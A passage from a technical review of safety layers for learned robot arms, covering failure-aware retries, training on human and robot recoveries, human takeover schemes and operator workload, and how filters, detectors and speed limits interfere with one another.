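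$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(a^-) - \ell(a^+)]\big)$$

Here $a^-$ is the failed chunk, $a^+$ is an alternative, and $\ell$ is the policy's error when it reconstructs a chunk from noise. This error is lower for chunks the policy is more likely to produce. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. All this takes 1.5 to 3 seconds. On the next attempt, the robot also adds small random changes to its movements.

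The table shows the simulated tests, which allowed up to five attempts and returned only the arm to its start in between.

| Simulated tasks | One attempt | Plain retries | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks from ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| Three tasks from RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

FAR's average gain over a single attempt is 17.6 percentage points. Plain retries account for about 12 of those points, and the adaptation and random changes together add about five. On a real arm, with up to three attempts and a person judging whether each had failed, the gain was 11.7 points, or 7 more successes in 60 runs. This result is encouraging, but there were too few runs to say much about any one task.

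Two variants did worse than plain retries, which succeeded in 68.3% of runs on the tasks in question. When the program only pushed the policy away from failed actions and offered no alternatives, the rate fell to 61.3%. When it reacted to drops in estimated value during an attempt, the rate fell to 56.2%, and the robot kept going back to earlier states without making progress. A stop-and-retry loop that triggers too easily can therefore lower the success rate.

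FAR also adds risk. Its random changes help a robot find a new grasp on a can, but near glass they can break things. Hao and colleagues smooth these changes on the real arm to protect it from jitter, and they list safer exploration as future work.

### Training on recoveries

A policy that can correct its own errors needs to be stopped less often, but ordinary demonstrations seldom teach this skill. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a recovery in only 3.7% of the demonstrations it sampled from DROID, a widely used robot dataset.

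One method collects recordings of recoveries from the policy's own mistakes. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it seems about to fail. The person moves the robot back to a familiar state and completes the current step, then the attempt ends. The policy trains on these recordings, and the process repeats. Ending the attempt matters because anything recorded afterwards would start from a state that the policy didn't reach by itself. In a simulated comparison, the policy improved faster when attempts ended this way than when the robot was allowed to continue.

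The policy goes back first because that is usually the easier skill. It can handle a shirt lying on the table in many positions, but it has to insert the hanger into the collar precisely. A policy that learns to back off gets more tries at the difficult part.

On a real two-armed robot, the policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours. The setups differ, so the comparison is loose, but they are unlikely to account for all of an eighteenfold difference in data. Across successive versions of the policy, success rose with the number of recoveries per successful attempt. Later versions also had more training, so the recoveries may not explain all of the improvement.

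Recording recoveries on a robot is slow. Ge and colleagues had people stage failures and fix them by hand in front of a first-person camera, which yielded about 517 recordings an hour, against 49 when people controlled a robot remotely. A hand moves differently from a gripper, so their system, EgoRecovery, uses the human recordings only to teach the policy how much correction remains and how it unfolds over time. The policy learns the direction and the contact from a smaller set of robot recoveries. A separate output, the gate, estimates whether the robot needs to recover and keeps the correction from affecting normal work.

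The table shows average success over four real tasks. All versions also trained on 50 ordinary robot demonstrations per task.

| Recovery data per task | From normal starts | From failure states |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Both, mixed directly | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Both, with EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Human recordings alone barely improved recovery, so they can supplement robot data but not replace it. The test also used the same kinds of failure states as training. With the gate always on, success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70%.

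That drop suggests a danger that Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured directly in *FailPoint-X*. They trained π0.5 on 2,320 simulated recoveries by a human operator. Its success from failure states rose to 51.9%, compared with 22.5% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But its success from normal starts fell from 43.9% to 14.0%. When they mixed in ordinary demonstrations, it fell only to 27.5%, but the policy recovered somewhat less often. Part of the loss occurred because the policy learned the slower movements produced by the operator's device. Under a stricter time limit, even the mixed version succeeded in only 2.7% of attempts, compared with 33.6% for the original. A team that tests only recovery could therefore deploy a policy that has become worse at its task from normal starts.

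### Handing over to a person

The robot still won't be able to judge some things, such as whether a glass has a hairline crack or whether someone's arm hurts, so the remaining safeguard is to ask a person.

Researchers first developed handovers to a person as a way to collect training data. In HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger (2021) lets the robot decide instead. It asks for help when a state is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, using thresholds set to fit a limit on human attention. Fleet-DAgger (2022) extended the idea to a few people supervising many robots.

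When a person takes over from the policy, the arm could hit something if it jumped to match the position of their hand. Hu and colleagues avoid this with a "clutch". While the person holds down a button on a handheld controller, the arm follows the controller's movements relative to the controller's starting position when the button was pressed. When the person releases the button, the policy takes over again.

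Human operators also fail sometimes. The operator in Li and colleagues' study succeeded in 88.8% of takeovers. A typical successful takeover lasted 7 seconds at the easiest level and 19 seconds at the hardest. The operator was practiced and started from a paused simulation, so nothing got worse while they worked out what had happened. Someone called to a real kitchen wouldn't have that advantage.

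The number of robots per person sets another limit. HALTER, the reset system described earlier, needed a person about once every eight minutes, for just under a minute each time. Suppose one person looks after several such robots, and the timing and length of the calls vary randomly. The last column uses the earlier example of a cup left balancing on a drawer, with a danger of 0.001 per second.

| Robots per person | Share of the person's time taken up | Average wait | Chance of damage during that wait |
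|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 25 seconds | 2% |
| 8 | 80% | 93 seconds | 9% |
| 12 | 96% | 3.9 minutes | 21% |

With twelve robots, the person is almost never idle, but the robots wait nine times as long as they do with four, and a stopped robot isn't always safe. The person would also have no time to watch for problems that no alarm had caught.

False alarms also take up people's attention. In the earlier example with FIPER's average rates, about 60% of alarms were false. A person who received every alarm would probably start to dismiss them. It makes more sense for the robot to handle minor, reversible failures itself and call a person only when there may be damage, a reset fails or it runs out of restarts.

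### The order in which the layers act

In one attempt at moving the cup, the safeguards would act in this order:

1. Before the arm moves, the program checks that the scene is valid. The controller's limits on speed, force and workspace are already active.
2. The policy outputs an action chunk.
3. The filter checks each action just before the robot executes it and changes it if necessary.
4. The controller applies its limits to the result. They come last so that they still hold if the filter crashes or makes a mistake.
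5. The failure detector watches the attempt. After an alarm, the arm stops in a way that suits what it is holding.
6. The program checks for damage. If there is none, it resets the scene, adapts the policy if it uses a method like FAR, and starts the next attempt.
7. A person takes over if something may be broken, if the reset fails or if no restarts remain.

The emergency stop overrides all of this at any point.

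### How the layers interfere

The fall from 30% to 5% in the sponge task is the clearest measured case of one safeguard undermining the rest of the system. Several other such cases are likely, but few experiments have tested full sets of safeguards together.

A filter can cause errors in a failure detector. If the filter steers the arm around an obstacle, the unfamiliar images may set off an alarm during a good attempt. To address this, engineers can set the detector's threshold using successful attempts that ran with the filter on. If the filter holds the arm at the obstacle's edge, the detector may miss the failure because the policy keeps planning the same motion with full confidence. A stall monitor would catch this failure.

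Speed limits and training on recoveries both make attempts longer. In simulation, the *RaC* policy's successful attempts took longer than those of policies trained in other ways because they included recoveries. A time limit chosen before such changes would stop some attempts that would otherwise succeed. Adapting the policy after a failure raises a similar problem, since the detector's threshold is based on the policy before it was adapted. Whoever changes the policy should recalibrate the monitor, but this is hard to do in the three seconds between FAR's attempts.

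The retreat after an alarm also has to pass through the filter, or the arm could back into someone. But with a person on one side and a hot pan on the other, there may be no movement that satisfies both barrier conditions. The designer has to decide in advance what the arm does in that case.

Filters can work against the person who takes over. In one of Ahmed and Begum's demonstrations, an operator steers the arm out of the region that TAIL-Safe considers safe, and the system locks the operator's device and moves the arm back. This is sensible if the operator has slipped, but not if the operator is pulling the arm off someone's hand and the "safe" region is only where the task usually succeeds. A person who takes over should be able to override a filter that predicts task success, while the limits on speed and force stay on.

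Finally, adding layers gives less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates, because the layers often rely on the same cameras. If a filter and a detector each miss 10% of dangerous situations, both miss only 1% if their errors are independent. But if half of each one's misses come from something the cameras can't pick up, such as a transparent glass, both miss about 5%. A third camera-based monitor would barely lower that figure, but a force sensor in the wrist could, because it doesn't need to see the glass.
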